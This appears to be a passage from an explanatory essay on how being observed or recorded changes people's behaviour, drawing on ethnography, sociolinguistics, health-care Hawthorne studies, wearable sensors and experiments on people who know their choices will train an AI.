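Some people perform for the ethnographer. Jill Fisher studied the clinical trials industry, in which companies test new drugs on volunteers. She once sat in while a doctor explained a trial to an elderly woman and her son, so that the woman could decide whether to enroll. The doctor seemed to behave differently because Fisher was there, but the woman and her son did not. Zahle takes this case from Monahan and Fisher (2010), *Benefits of “Observer Effects”*. Fisher also talked to the staff who enrolled volunteers. When they commented on how suitable different racial groups were for trials, she noticed them trying to sound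 more politically correct than usual.

People may also try to recruit a researcher to their side, or to thwart her. Zahle describes a study by Barbara Paterson in which one participant wrongly believed that Paterson secretly wanted to show that all nursing schools should belong to universities. The participant opposed this, so she praised the schools outside universities. She was responding to a demand characteristic, but unlike Orne's obliging volunteers, she tried to thwart what she thought the researcher wanted.

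Some people take an interest in the notes a researcher keeps on them. Quality Research International quotes the researcher Filby, whose subjects at a workplace kept calling "write this down Mike" or "don't write this down Mike!" He once snapped at a worker for looking at his notes, and they both apologized. The next day he brought typed notes to share with her and other women on the staff, which led them to discuss the ideas he was developing. Later another employee wrote notes on him and gave them to him.

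Kawulich (2005), in *Participant Observation as a Data Collection Method*, lists several ways people keep a researcher out: they switch to a language she doesn't know, change the subject when she arrives, move out of earshot or don't invite her. They may also mislead her. Margaret Mead studied adolescent girls in Samoa in the 1920s, and many years later another anthropologist, Freeman, suggested that they had told her what they wanted her to believe. Kawulich also uses the dispute to show how much a researcher's picture depends on which informants she relies on. If the choice of informants explains the disagreement, the girls need not have lied to Mead.

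### Long stays, low profiles and covert work

Until about the 1980s, most ethnographers thought that reactions like these spoiled the data, and some still do. On this view, a researcher's notes are good only if nobody was reacting to her when she made them, so she should do what she can to prevent such reactions.

Ethnographers usually try to reduce reactivity by staying a long time. Bronislaw Malinowski, who lived among the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific, wrote in 1922 that they saw him every day and eventually stopped being curious, alarmed or self-conscious. This is plausible, but he had no record of island life without him to compare with his notes. People may also get used to a stranger's presence long before they trust him with secrets. The next section covers attempts to measure how quickly people get used to being observed.

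A long stay can also leave gaps in the record if the researcher becomes reluctant to publish. Frank Hamilton Cushing spent four and a half years with the Zuni people of the American Southwest from about 1879. A pueblo adopted him and initiated him into its priesthood. The Zuni may have hidden less from him than from a newcomer, but he published little about them. Critics said he had lost his objectivity, while Kawulich suggests that he may have respected the Zuni too much to publish more. She has hesitated to write about Muscogee religious ceremonies for a similar reason.

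Researchers also try to be less conspicuous. *The Paradox from Within*, an article about recordings made at a university in Denmark, describes a fieldworker who dressed casually and avoided talking much to the people he was studying. It also describes a team that invited participants to a home and gave them pasta and beer. That probably relaxed people, but being guests also gave them a reason to behave well.

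In *How do they eat*, a study of university students in China and New Zealand, the ethnographer for the Chinese group posted every one of his own meals to a group chat for 90 days, just as he was asking the students to do. This was meant to make the students feel less observed by letting them observe him, and the researchers thought it was probably among their most effective measures. However, his posts also showed the students what he ate and what he considered worth filming, and some of them may have copied him.

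A covert researcher tells nobody about the study, so people can't react to knowing about it, though they may still react to her as a person. The ethical problem is that they can't refuse to take part. Suppose a researcher takes a job in a secure unit for young offenders without saying why. A boy who tells her about a crime thinks he is confiding in a member of staff, and he can't decide whether he wants it in a book. If someone recognizes him from her account, he may be harmed by her decision to publish it.

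Recording conversations secretly and asking for permission afterwards only partly solves the problems of consent and reactivity. *The Paradox from Within* mentions a researcher, Martin, who did this. People could keep their words out of the study, but Martin had already heard them. He was also near enough to overhear the conversations, so his presence could still have affected what people said.

The harm can also reach later researchers. When Kawulich began her fieldwork, she learned that the Muscogee felt other researchers had taken information from interviews and observations and published it without permission or proper credit. People with that experience have good reason to tell the next researcher less, so covert work may avoid reactivity in one study and increase it in another. A covert researcher also can't openly ask how her presence is affecting people.

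### What a staged performance shows

Monahan and Fisher recommend that ethnographers form close ties with the people they study rather than keep their distance. They argue that even a performance staged for the observer often reveals something important. What performers choose to show depends on what they think good conduct looks like and what criticism they fear.

Suppose the doctor went through the risks of the trial more slowly than usual because Fisher was listening. That would show that he knew how to explain them properly and thought an outsider might check. If he rushes the explanation on other days, ignorance isn't the reason, so a training course probably won't help. Fisher could not have learned this from a hidden recording of an ordinary meeting, which would show only the rushed version.

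Institutional ethnographers, who study how organizations shape everyday work, can learn from changes in behavior caused by being observed. According to *Observation and Institutional Ethnography*, they want to know how the activities they observe connect to the institutions that govern them. For example, if a nurse starts filling in a form whenever a researcher appears, it may be a form that inspectors usually ask to see.

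But a performance is informative in this way only if the researcher recognizes it as one. If Fisher had taken the doctor's conduct for his normal routine, she could have concluded that patients got careful explanations every day. A performance can also reflect what someone thinks the observer cares about, which may differ from what the performer cares about.

Monahan and Fisher also dispute the idea that people censor themselves when an ethnographer is present, and they give examples of informants behaving questionably in front of them. *Barriers to the implementation of psychosocial interventions on acute mental health wards* similarly reports that observers saw staff behave in socially undesirable ways, even though some staff doubted the observers' motives. The researchers took this as a sign that some staff easily forgot about the observers.

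Alternatively, the same researchers suggest, staff may have become so used to the culture of the ward that they no longer noticed it, so they could have been fully aware of the observer and seen nothing to hide. The observers spent most of their time in corridors, lounges, dining areas and activity rooms, and stayed out of patients' bedrooms. The bad conduct they saw refutes the claim that people always hide such conduct from an observer, but there may have been more that they did not see.

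### Working out what people reacted to

Zahle defends a view that gives researchers more to check. She argues that notes on people who were reacting can be good evidence about ordinary life, provided the researcher also has a true account of whether they reacted, how and why. She calls such data "reactivity transparent" and describes four ways of achieving it:

| What the researcher knows | Example | What she can conclude |
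|---|---|---|
| Nobody was reacting | The Trobriand Islanders, if Malinowski was right | People would have acted the same without her |
| Only some people were reacting | The doctor, but not the woman and her son | The others' behavior was their own |
| The direction of the reaction | Trial staff who watched their language | They usually spoke less carefully |
| What caused the reaction | Young offenders who saw a researcher as a respectable adult | They would talk like this to other such adults |

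The trial staff are the simplest case. If Fisher was right that they were being more careful than usual, the number of crude remarks she heard is a minimum for an ordinary day, but she doesn't know how much higher the usual number is. If she heard three in an hour, there might usually be four or 20.

Zahle herself qualifies the conclusion about the woman and her son. They may have ignored Fisher, but the doctor they were answering had not. If he was explaining the trial unusually well, the woman had better information than most patients get. Fisher's notes would then show how she responded to a good explanation, and other patients might enroll more or less readily after an ordinary one.

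Knowing why people react to a researcher can make the researcher's notes good evidence for some questions but not others. Bengtsson found that the young offenders in her study mostly saw her as an adult who represented society and its mainstream values, and that this affected what they told her about their backgrounds and their plans for the future. She therefore read the interviews as evidence of what they would tell any adult of that kind, such as a social worker. The interviews don't show what the young offenders say to each other about their plans.

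Zahle's standard is hard to meet because the account of the reaction has to be true. A researcher who wrongly thinks people were on their best behavior will correct her notes in the wrong direction, and Zahle concedes that even a careful researcher may not find enough evidence to be sure. Zahle also accepts that her argument doesn't apply to every kind of data. Jiménez-Buedo holds that in a single economics experiment, researchers should draw causal conclusions only from behavior that was not reactive.

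### The observer's paradox

People tend to speak more carefully when a linguist is listening. This was a problem for William Labov, who in the 1960s wanted to know how New Yorkers pronounced certain sounds in everyday conversation, for example whether they sounded the *r* in "beard" and "fire". He called the problem the observer's paradox, because linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them but can find out only by observing them.

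In *The Isolation of Contextual Styles* (1972), Labov explains why he couldn't just listen in bars or on the subway. Eavesdropping would have reduced reactivity, but the people who go to bars, or who talk loudly enough in restaurants for strangers to overhear, don't represent the whole city. He needed a random sample, and to compare many speakers he needed formal interviews, even though they produce careful speech.

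Labov scored each person's *r* as the percentage of possible places where they pronounced it. He could easily make people's speech more formal by asking them to read a text aloud, but making it less formal was harder. At first he and his colleagues told people they were conducting an "American Language Survey". In later studies they gave a broader topic, such as "common-sense learning", but the interviews remained about as formal, because one person was still asking questions and the other answering.

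Labov thought that people spoke carefully because they were paying attention to their speech, so he looked for ways to occupy that attention. His best-known method was to ask whether the speaker had ever been in danger of death. A man describing how he nearly drowned pays little attention to how he pronounces his *r*s. Labov also used interruptions, such as someone else coming into the room, and interviewed groups of friends, who could talk to each other instead of to him.

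These techniques can produce more casual speech, but they don't prove that people talk the same way when no one is recording. The man may have told his drowning story many times and have a special way of telling it. *Is the sociolinguistic interview a useful tool for gathering data* (Cukor-Avila, 2022) examines how the kind of interview affects speech, using recordings of 67 African American residents of Springville, Texas. It counts how often they left out a form of "be", as in "she tired", or a verb ending, as in "he walk".

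The kind of interview changed how some people spoke but not others, and the same person did not always use both features consistently across kinds of interview. Some people used these features much more often in later interviews. Cukor-Avila found no way to predict whose speech would change or which features would be affected, so linguists can't estimate everyday speech by applying a fixed correction to interview speech. Cukor-Avila recommends interviewing each person several times in different settings.

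### Talking about the recorder

Speakers sometimes mention the recorder. Speer and Hutchby (2003), in *From ethics to analytics*, examined such moments in recordings from three research settings. They found that people use the recorder as a resource in conversation, for instance by joking about it together. Many researchers worry that a recorder makes talk less natural, but Speer and Hutchby proposed studying these moments instead of assuming that it only inhibits people.

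*The Paradox from Within* gives a detailed example using conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns and respond to one another. A student, Sara, has come to see a counselor, Adam. The researcher switches on the cameras, puts an audio recorder on the table between them and leaves. Adam draws a line at the top of his notepad and says "yes", which usually prompts a student to explain why she has come. Sara instead looks at the recorder and says with a laugh that it's really quite strange.

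Adam answers, "I hope you can abstract yourself from it", and offers to have the recording stopped. Sara declines, saying that people just have to get used to it, and then tells him why she came. Adam acts as the person in charge of the research as well as the meeting, although both had to consent to the research. They also agree that researchers want participants to carry on as if the recorder weren't there.

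That agreement makes the rest of the recording harder to interpret. Some researchers search their recordings for references to the equipment and, if they find only a few, conclude that it didn't intrude. But Sara might have kept thinking about the recorder and not mentioned it because she believed a good participant shouldn't. If she had meant to tell Adam about a drinking problem and decided against it, the transcript might contain no sign of this.

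Speer and Hutchby had argued that researchers worry about recorders because they expect to observe life as if through a one-way mirror. Hammersley (2003), in *'Analytics' are no substitute for methodology*, replied that researchers can worry about reactivity without holding that naive view. He also argued that Speer and Hutchby's approach avoids the problem only if conversation analysis is the sole legitimate kind of social research. A researcher studying how people use a recorder in conversation can treat every mention of it as data, but one studying what students tell their counselors still needs to know what the students left out.

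In their rejoinder, *Methodology Needs Analytics*, Speer and Hutchby thought close analysis could supply evidence for claims about reactivity that researchers otherwise just assert. They said they did not want to replace the usual concerns about method, which is a more modest position and easier to defend. Sara's laugh and her glance at the table are better evidence that the recorder affected her than a general warning that recorders affect people. Hammersley's objection still holds for effects that people don't show.

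### Asking, cross-checking and noticing slips

Unlike a camera left running in a room, an ethnographer can look for the effects of observation by asking people about them. In *Understanding the drivers of poor infection prevention control (IPC) practices*, researchers who observed staff at four Kenyan health facilities noted moments when they suspected that someone was acting to please them, and inferred that the person usually did the opposite. In later conversations, the researchers could discuss why people had acted as they did in those moments.

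Researchers risk error if they infer that their presence changed someone's behavior without asking that person about it later. Suppose a nurse puts on gloves as soon as a researcher walks in. She may seldom wear gloves when no one is watching, or she may have been about to treat a patient with an open wound. Asking her could settle it, but she may also want to please the researcher with her answer.

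It therefore helps to ask somebody else, such as a colleague who was on the ward last week, what the nurse does when no researcher is around. Zahle counts such descriptions as evidence about reactivity, along with what the researcher sees later in her stay. Older documents can also help because, as Zahle points out, a study can't have influenced the minutes of a meeting held before it began. The people at that meeting may still have had an audience in mind, since they knew someone was taking minutes.

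People also slip out of a performance, especially when several of them have to keep it up. Zahle gives the example of someone saying "don't talk like that in the presence of a woman", from which a female researcher learns how the men talk when she isn't there. Or suppose everyone on a ward has worn gloves all morning, and a porter comes in and asks why they're all wearing them today. A camera might record his question, but an ethnographer can follow him into the corridor and ask what he meant.

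All this takes time, and a researcher can do it in only a few places. The Kenyan researchers call their study a small pilot and its results suggestive, not representative. Even a long stay gives an uneven sample of people's time. Kawulich cites a review that found anthropologists had collected more data on politics and religion, which took up less than 3 percent of people's time, than on eating and sleeping, which took up more than 60 percent.

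## Whether people get used to being recorded

Ethnographers stay for months hoping people will get used to them, and researchers who use cameras often expect people to adjust faster. In *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults*, some participants said they felt self-conscious at first but soon forgot the camera. If most people forget it, reactivity is mainly a problem at the start of a recording, and researchers can deal with it by waiting. But people can be wrong about whether a camera affects them, so it is better to measure how their behavior changes over time than to ask them.

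Suppose a company puts a camera over the sink in an office kitchen and counts what percentage of cups people wash each day. If people get used to the camera, the figure should jump when it goes up and then fall back toward the earlier level. A simple equation for day d is:

cups washed = U + P + T × (1/2)^(d − 1)

U is the percentage people would wash without a camera. T is a temporary reaction, which in this version halves every day, and P is a reaction that never fades. The table gives invented figures for three kitchens:

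| Kitchen | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Without a camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 76 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 61 | 50 |

Nobody in kitchen A reacts to the camera. In kitchen B, the camera raises the washing rate by 20 points, and the rate stays there. Footage from both kitchens shows the same steady rate. People in kitchen C appear to be returning to normal, but their rate settles at 60 percent, 10 points above what it would be without the camera. From footage alone, the company can work out the temporary effect of the camera, but it can only see the usual rate and the lasting effect added together. To separate those two, it needs a count from before the camera went up or from a similar kitchen without one.

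### Doctors with an observer in the room

*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) tracked how doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania responded to being observed. A doctor from the research team sat in on consultations without commenting on them. As patients left, the researchers asked them which of the recommended questions and examinations their doctor had covered. They also interviewed patients seen before the team arrived. By the patients' accounts, quality was steady beforehand, rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, and then fell back close to its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations.

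In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap Between a Doctor's Best* (2008), Leonard and Masatu explain that 211 of the 320 patients saw one of 12 observed doctors, and the rest saw unobserved colleagues at the same facilities. The colleagues' quality did not change significantly, so fatigue over the day is unlikely to be the only reason the observed doctors' quality declined. But the sample is small, and the researchers had data on an average of only 11 consultations after the team arrived, so the end of the curve depends on the doctors who saw the most patients.

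The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten that a colleague was sitting in the room. Leonard and Masatu think the doctors felt less pressure over time because the observer gave no feedback and they had nothing to gain by impressing him. They may also have found the extra effort hard to keep up.

In Leonard and Masatu's model, the quality of care, q, is a fraction of the best a doctor can provide, θ:

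q = λ(s) × θ

The fraction λ rises with scrutiny, s, but each additional bit of scrutiny adds less. Imagine two doctors who could each cover 80 percent of the recommended items. One has a strict employer and usually covers 76 percent, while the other has little supervision and usually covers 56 percent. If an observer brings them both up to 80 percent, the first improves by 4 percentage points and the second by 24.

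Results from a larger set of more than 1,100 consultations by 80 doctors fit this model. Quality fell over the course of the observation among doctors in government facilities but stayed nearly flat among the others. Leonard and Masatu argue that the others already worked close to their best because their employers could reward or punish them. Steady behavior under observation can therefore also mean that people are already responding to someone else and have little room to react to a new observer.

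People can also do more of something as they get used to an observer. In one organization, doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests when the observer first arrived and more as the observation went on. The organization had asked its doctors to order more tests, which patients paid for, and the research team had doubted that the patients' symptoms justified the tests. Leonard and Masatu conclude that the doctors were uncomfortable with the policy when another doctor was watching.

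Health workers elsewhere have reacted less to observers. In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, the workers' registers showed correct care for 66 percent of the children they treated in front of a survey team and 68 percent of those they had treated earlier. However, the workers filled in the registers themselves, so the registers may not capture every change in their behavior. In *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, openly observed care scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher than care given to standardized patients, who are actors pretending to be ill, but the difference ranged from −1.7 to 61.1 points depending on the measure.

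### Soap with a motion sensor

Ram, Luby and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Measures of Handwashing Behavior*, gave households in rural Bangladesh bars of soap with motion sensors inside. The bars looked ordinary, but the researchers had told the households that the "special" soap collected information on its use. When they took the bars back, 43 percent of the sensors were visible. The study therefore compares days when people knew about a sensor with days when they also had a visitor.

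The visitor, an observer, stayed for five hours. In 21 homes, she came on the fourth full day after the soap arrived. These households used soap an average of 4.8 times during her visit, compared with 3.4 times in the same hours on earlier days. In 24 other homes, where she came on the eighth day, the average rose from 5.3 to 7.6. Both increases were slightly more than 40 percent, but households differed a good deal. *Is structured observation a valid technique to measure handwashing behavior* (2010), a journal article on the study, reports that soap movements increased by at least 20 percent in 62 percent of households and at least doubled in 22 percent.

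It is less clear whether people got used to the soap itself. The first group used it 9.0 times on the first full day and 7.6 times a day on the next two, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the second group showed no drop. Even if people had stopped thinking about the sensor, they still reacted to the observer, so getting used to one kind of observation doesn't stop them from reacting to another.

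The researchers sent observers to nine of the homes on three consecutive days to see whether people would get used to them. Soap use did not differ significantly between the first and third days. But with so few homes, the researchers had only a 26 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a use per visit.

*Impact of duration of structured observations on measurement of handwashing behavior* (Halder, Molyneaux and colleagues, 2013) examined whether mothers washed their hands with soap less often as the five-hour visits went on. Observers counted handwashing with soap at important moments, such as before eating or after cleaning a child. At the rate of the first 90 minutes, mothers would have washed an average of 0.57 times in the remaining three and a half hours, and the observers counted 0.55. Although these figures give little support for the idea, Halder and colleagues still suspect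 that mothers react most to being observed early in a visit, and they suggest leaving out the early part if larger studies agree.

The sensors recorded over 40 percent more soap use than usual in the same homes. Without that data, researchers might take the flat line in the observers' counts as a sign that mothers weren't reacting. The reaction may well have lasted for the whole visit, as in kitchen B. This conclusion is tentative, because the mothers washed with soap only about a dozen times in total in the first 90 minutes, and the sensors also recorded soap use by other people and for other purposes.

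### Step counters

A step counter can change how much people walk by reminding them that someone is studying them or by showing them their progress. Researchers can measure the effect of seeing the step count by comparing people whose displays are sealed with people whose displays are not. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of being reminded of the study, because both groups know they are wearing a counter.

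*Expected values for pedometer-determined physical activity in older populations* describes a study by Marshall and colleagues in which older adults took 400 more steps a day with unsealed step counters than with sealed ones. They wore the unsealed counters first, so their step counts may have dropped partly because they were getting used to wearing a counter at all.

According to *Is Pedometer-Determined Physical Activity Decreasing in Czech Adults*, Clemes and Deans suggested that people's reaction to being monitored lasts for a week when they can see their steps and write them down. The Czech survey used unsealed counters and step diaries for exactly seven days, so it may not have recorded any ordinary days. The Czech researchers argue that the trend is still reliable because they used the same method every year. This is reasonable if people reacted equally strongly each year, but the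 method doesn't show how much people usually walk.

In *Reliability of pedometer data in samples of youth and older women*, people wore unsealed pedometers for five days, and their daily totals stayed about the same. The researchers acknowledge that the pedometers may have raised the totals on all five days, and that they would have needed a measurement from beforehand to find out. *Hawthorne Effect in Screening Ambulatory Activity Status Using Wearable Pedometers* reports that men walked more during a week with sham step-counting watches, but the size of the increase depended on their age group, so a standard correction wouldn't solve this problem.

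### Recorders and cameras worn all day

The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues developed the Electronically Activated Recorder to sample the sounds of daily life. In *Associations between psychometrically assessed life history strategy and daily behavior*, participants carried an iPod that recorded 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes for three days, except between midnight and six in the morning, which amounted to only 4 percent of their waking time. They knew the general pattern but couldn't tell when the iPod was recording, so they couldn't behave well just for the recordings. However, someone who worries about the recorder has to be careful all the time, because it could be on at any moment.

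Participants could also listen to their recordings in private and delete any they wanted before the researchers heard them. This gives people less to fear, so they may behave more naturally. But it also lets them remove the most embarrassing moments from the data.

*New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) reports that earlier research found wearers mostly followed the instructions and didn't find the recorder very obtrusive. Because California requires everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded, Manson and Robbins had participants wear a button with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded". Even if a wearer stops thinking about the recorder, someone reading the button can remind her of it.

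Some people find it hard to forget a camera on their clothes. In *Feasibility of wearable camera use to improve the accuracy of dietary assessment*, 20 adults wore a camera to help researchers find out what they ate. One said they forgot about it during the day, but nine said they stayed aware of it, especially of whether it was pointing at their food. Two said they snacked less, and seven found the camera invasive in the bathroom or in public. In *Acceptability of Novel Life Logging Technology to Determine Context of Sedentary Behavior*, all six older adults said that wearing a camera and an activity monitor had not changed their behavior, and two said they forgot they were wearing them.

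These answers come from people who agreed to wear a camera. According to *Automated wearable cameras for improving recall of diet and time use*, response rates in such studies ranged from 16 to 89 percent, and several research teams blamed the camera for their difficulty finding participants. If the people who mind cameras most refuse to wear them, studies of volunteers will make getting used to a camera seem easier than it is for most people. Even so, participants in six studies said they had changed their behavior because of the camera.

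Wearers can usually stop the recording. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Measuring Travel to School Using a Wearable Camera*, pupils aged 13 to 15 wore cameras on their way to and from school for a week. The researchers asked them to keep the cameras on during the school day so that the novelty would wear off. But the pupils could take the camera off at any time, press a button to stop it for seven minutes, or delete pictures the next morning. These protections are necessary, but they make the pictures less representative, because a pupil who remembers the camera when something awkward happens can keep that moment out of the record. Wearers in other studies often forgot to put the camera on or charge it, so a gap in the pictures may mean that someone was avoiding the camera or had forgotten about it.

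Other people may react to a camera even when the wearer no longer does. In *Exploring the opportunities for food and drink purchasing and consumption by teenagers*, a participant said that when the wearer first put the camera on, people didn't want to stand in front of it because it might take their picture. Close friends may get used to it within a few days, but it is new to every stranger the wearer meets. If she is recording how other people treat her, wearing the camera for a week beforehand won't make them act normally.

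### What brings awareness back

People who have forgotten a camera may remember it when they have something to hide. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes a recording from a study by Hofset Larsen and colleagues in which a doctor briefly leaves the room and the patient and his wife begin a quiet, private conversation. She then looks toward the camera and signals to him to be quiet. The couple may have behaved naturally until then, but the recording doesn't contain the conversation they would have had without the camera.

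Someone may also remember the camera because he wants a witness. In another recording, from a study by Karlsen and colleagues, a nurse doesn't notice that a patient is trying to communicate. The patient looks into the camera and shakes his head in frustration.

People can get used to a device by thinking about it less often or by learning that it has no consequences for them. The second probably explains more of what happened in Tanzania, where the observer remained in plain sight. This second kind of habituation can end suddenly. If the office manager puts a photo of someone's dirty cup in the Friday email, everyone who reads it learns that the camera can have consequences, including people who had stopped worrying about it months ago.

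People may also keep reacting to observation if they are repeatedly reminded of it. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, studied malaria care at 18 health facilities in Tanzania. On two randomly chosen days a week for a year, an interviewer told the staff that she was there and then questioned patients as they left. The researchers used the staff's own records of 19,579 consultations to compare interview days with other days.

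The odds that staff had recorded a malaria test result were 11 percent higher overall on interview days than on other days, which could be due to chance. The difference changed significantly over the year. The odds were 20 percent higher at the beginning, 24 percent lower in the middle and 62 percent higher at the end. This doesn't look like habituation, but it isn't clear why reminding staff that they were being observed would have reduced recording in the middle of the year. Staff also knew that researchers were photographing their records from all days, so the study compares two levels of observation and may underestimate the effect of being observed.

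In *Changing health care provider performance through measurement*, Leonard and Masatu (2017) found that repeated visits could improve care for more than a year. They measured how well 96 Tanzanian clinicians followed guidelines several times over ten weeks. The clinicians' care improved during the study, whereas any early improvement should have faded if they had simply got used to the researchers. Eighteen months later, the 45 clinicians whom the researchers measured again still scored five percentage points higher than at the start.

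Leonard and Masatu think the visits reminded clinicians what people expected of them. But the researchers also gave them information and encouragement, so the improvement was not due to measurement alone. The 45 clinicians who were measured again may have been more committed than the rest, and being measured again may have made them more careful. Still, the result shows that behavior can stay different after observation stops or becomes rare, for example because people have formed a habit. When that happens, waiting longer won't restore how people behaved before the researchers arrived.

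### Leaving out the first day

Discarding the first day of a recording removes the part of the reaction that fades within a day. In kitchen C, people wash an average of 66 percent of cups over the five days, compared with 50 percent without a camera. Leaving out the first day lowers the average only to 64 percent. Keeping only the fifth day would still give a figure 11 points too high.

How much it helps to leave out the earliest observations depends on how quickly people adjust. In the smaller Tanzanian study, leaving out the first 10 to 15 consultations would have removed most of the reaction but also most of the data. If people react to a visible step counter for a week, leaving out the first day still leaves six affected days. In kitchen B, leaving out the first day makes no difference.

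Leaving out the first day can also introduce an error if that day differs from the others for a reason unrelated to being recorded. For example, if every recording starts on a Monday and lasts less than a week, the remaining data contain no Mondays.

Waiting longer for people to get used to a camera doesn't add the people who refused it to the study or restore the pictures that wearers deleted. It also can't prevent the situation in the doctor's office, because a couple can remember the camera as easily on the tenth day as on the first.

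## People who know that their behavior will train an AI

The couple in the doctor's office worried about who might watch the recording. When a recording trains an AI, it's possible that nobody will ever watch it. A learning system doesn't think well or badly of anyone, but what people do in front of it can affect how it treats them and others later. Someone who likes cats might swipe past a cat video to teach the software not to show her a week of them, rather than out of embarrassment.

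*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports experiments in which people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. The paper also cites evidence that people may behave worse when they are dealing only with a machine. In an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a person. The paper's other example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

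### Turning down money to train an AI

Treiman and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often refuse offers below about $3.

In the first experiment, 213 online participants each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. These participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. They refused offers of $3 or less more often than the comparison group did, but accepted offers of $4 or more just as often. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no detectable difference.

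The stakes were very small. Players earned about 85 cents for six minutes, plus 5 percent of what they had won in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, refusing every offer of $3 or less would have lowered a player's expected bonus by 5 cents. WashU's announcement of the later experiments, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, mentions players giving up "a few bucks", which greatly overstates the cost in this version.

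Some players may have been thinking of their own earnings. The bonus would rise to 15 percent in the follow-up session, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn them another 45 cents. To check this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 335 people and told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group refused low offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups refused more low offers than people who had heard nothing about training and, unlike in the first experiment, more $4 offers as well.

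By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, training an AI lowered people's acceptance of low offers by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. The effect was nearly the same whether people trained the AI for themselves or for others, but the experiment could have missed a difference as large as 0.3 standard deviations. Self-interest may therefore have played some part, though people clearly accepted fewer low offers even when training the AI for others.

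A wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. Nobody told the players to teach fairness, but they saw a label about training in every round and could infer that the researchers cared what the AI learned. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between people they openly asked to do more of something and people they asked to do less. If each request accounted for half of that gap, an open request in one direction would shift behavior by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is enough to explain most of the effect in the first experiment but only about half of the effect in the second.

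### Watching, habit and intuition

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In one experiment, the researchers removed the webcam picture, which might have made players feel watched. Players who were training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The picture therefore can't be the whole explanation, but being watched may still have affected the choices, because players in every group knew that researchers were recording them. The experiments measure how people respond to learning what a record is for, beyond any reaction to being recorded.

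The change also outlasted the training. When players came back two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept refusing low offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become habitual, but five minutes or so on a task would be a short time to form a habit. Players may instead have decided during the first session that $2 was an insulting offer, and not changed their minds. Whatever the cause, a developer who wanted a record of these people's ordinary choices couldn't get one just by switching off the training. The same difficulty arises with the Tanzanian clinicians whose care was still better 18 months after researchers had visited them repeatedly.

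The players' motives are less clear. The researchers didn't ask about them, and Wouter Kool told WashU that players may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences for the AI. Players also had to guess how the AI would learn. After a refusal, an AI designed to earn as much as possible would learn to offer more, but one designed to keep the other player's earnings low would learn that low offers work well.

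*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which people trained an AI that would respond to offers in a follow-up session, rather than make them. Some players would make offers to the AI themselves. A selfish player in that position should accept every offer, both to get the money now and to teach the AI to accept whatever he offers it later. Players nevertheless refused unfair offers, and the researchers infer that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. The refusals are strong evidence that players were not planning to earn more later, but they are consistent with either a wish to teach fairness or annoyance at a bad offer.

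It matters to a developer whether people are teaching an AI how they behave or how they want it to behave. Lauren Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in the article that GovTech republished, that people might drive especially carefully if their driving would train a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never did so might be more dangerous. Careful demonstrations could help developers decide how the car should treat pedestrians. But the car also has to predict what the driver behind it will do at a yellow light, and for that it needs data on how people drive when they aren't teaching anyone.

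### Whether people read the notice

Most people whose behavior trains an AI click through a consent form once, rather than seeing a reminder every few seconds. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested something closer to this in two experiments, again using the ultimatum game. Some players could decide whether their choices would train an AI, and could read about how it would use them. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it refused more low offers.

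Treiman and colleagues conclude that a notice changes the data only when people engage with it. But the players chose whether to read the notice, and people who read about how their choices will affect others may already care more about fairness. In that case, some of the difference between readers and non-readers comes from who chose to read rather than from the effect of reading. In the second experiment, brief and detailed notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in play, so a longer notice is unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers' CDM Lab lists the paper as submitted, not yet published.

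If the result holds up, a dataset collected after people sign a consent form contains both ordinary choices, from people who have forgotten what they agreed to, and choices meant to teach the AI, from people who remember. A developer who knows only that everyone consented can't tell the two apart.

All of these experiments come from the same three researchers and use the same game, played for small sums. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing other games, such as the dictator game, and higher stakes, since people accept more unfair offers when there is more money to lose. Replication by other researchers would also help, particularly of the finding that the change in behavior persists after training.

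### Showing and doing

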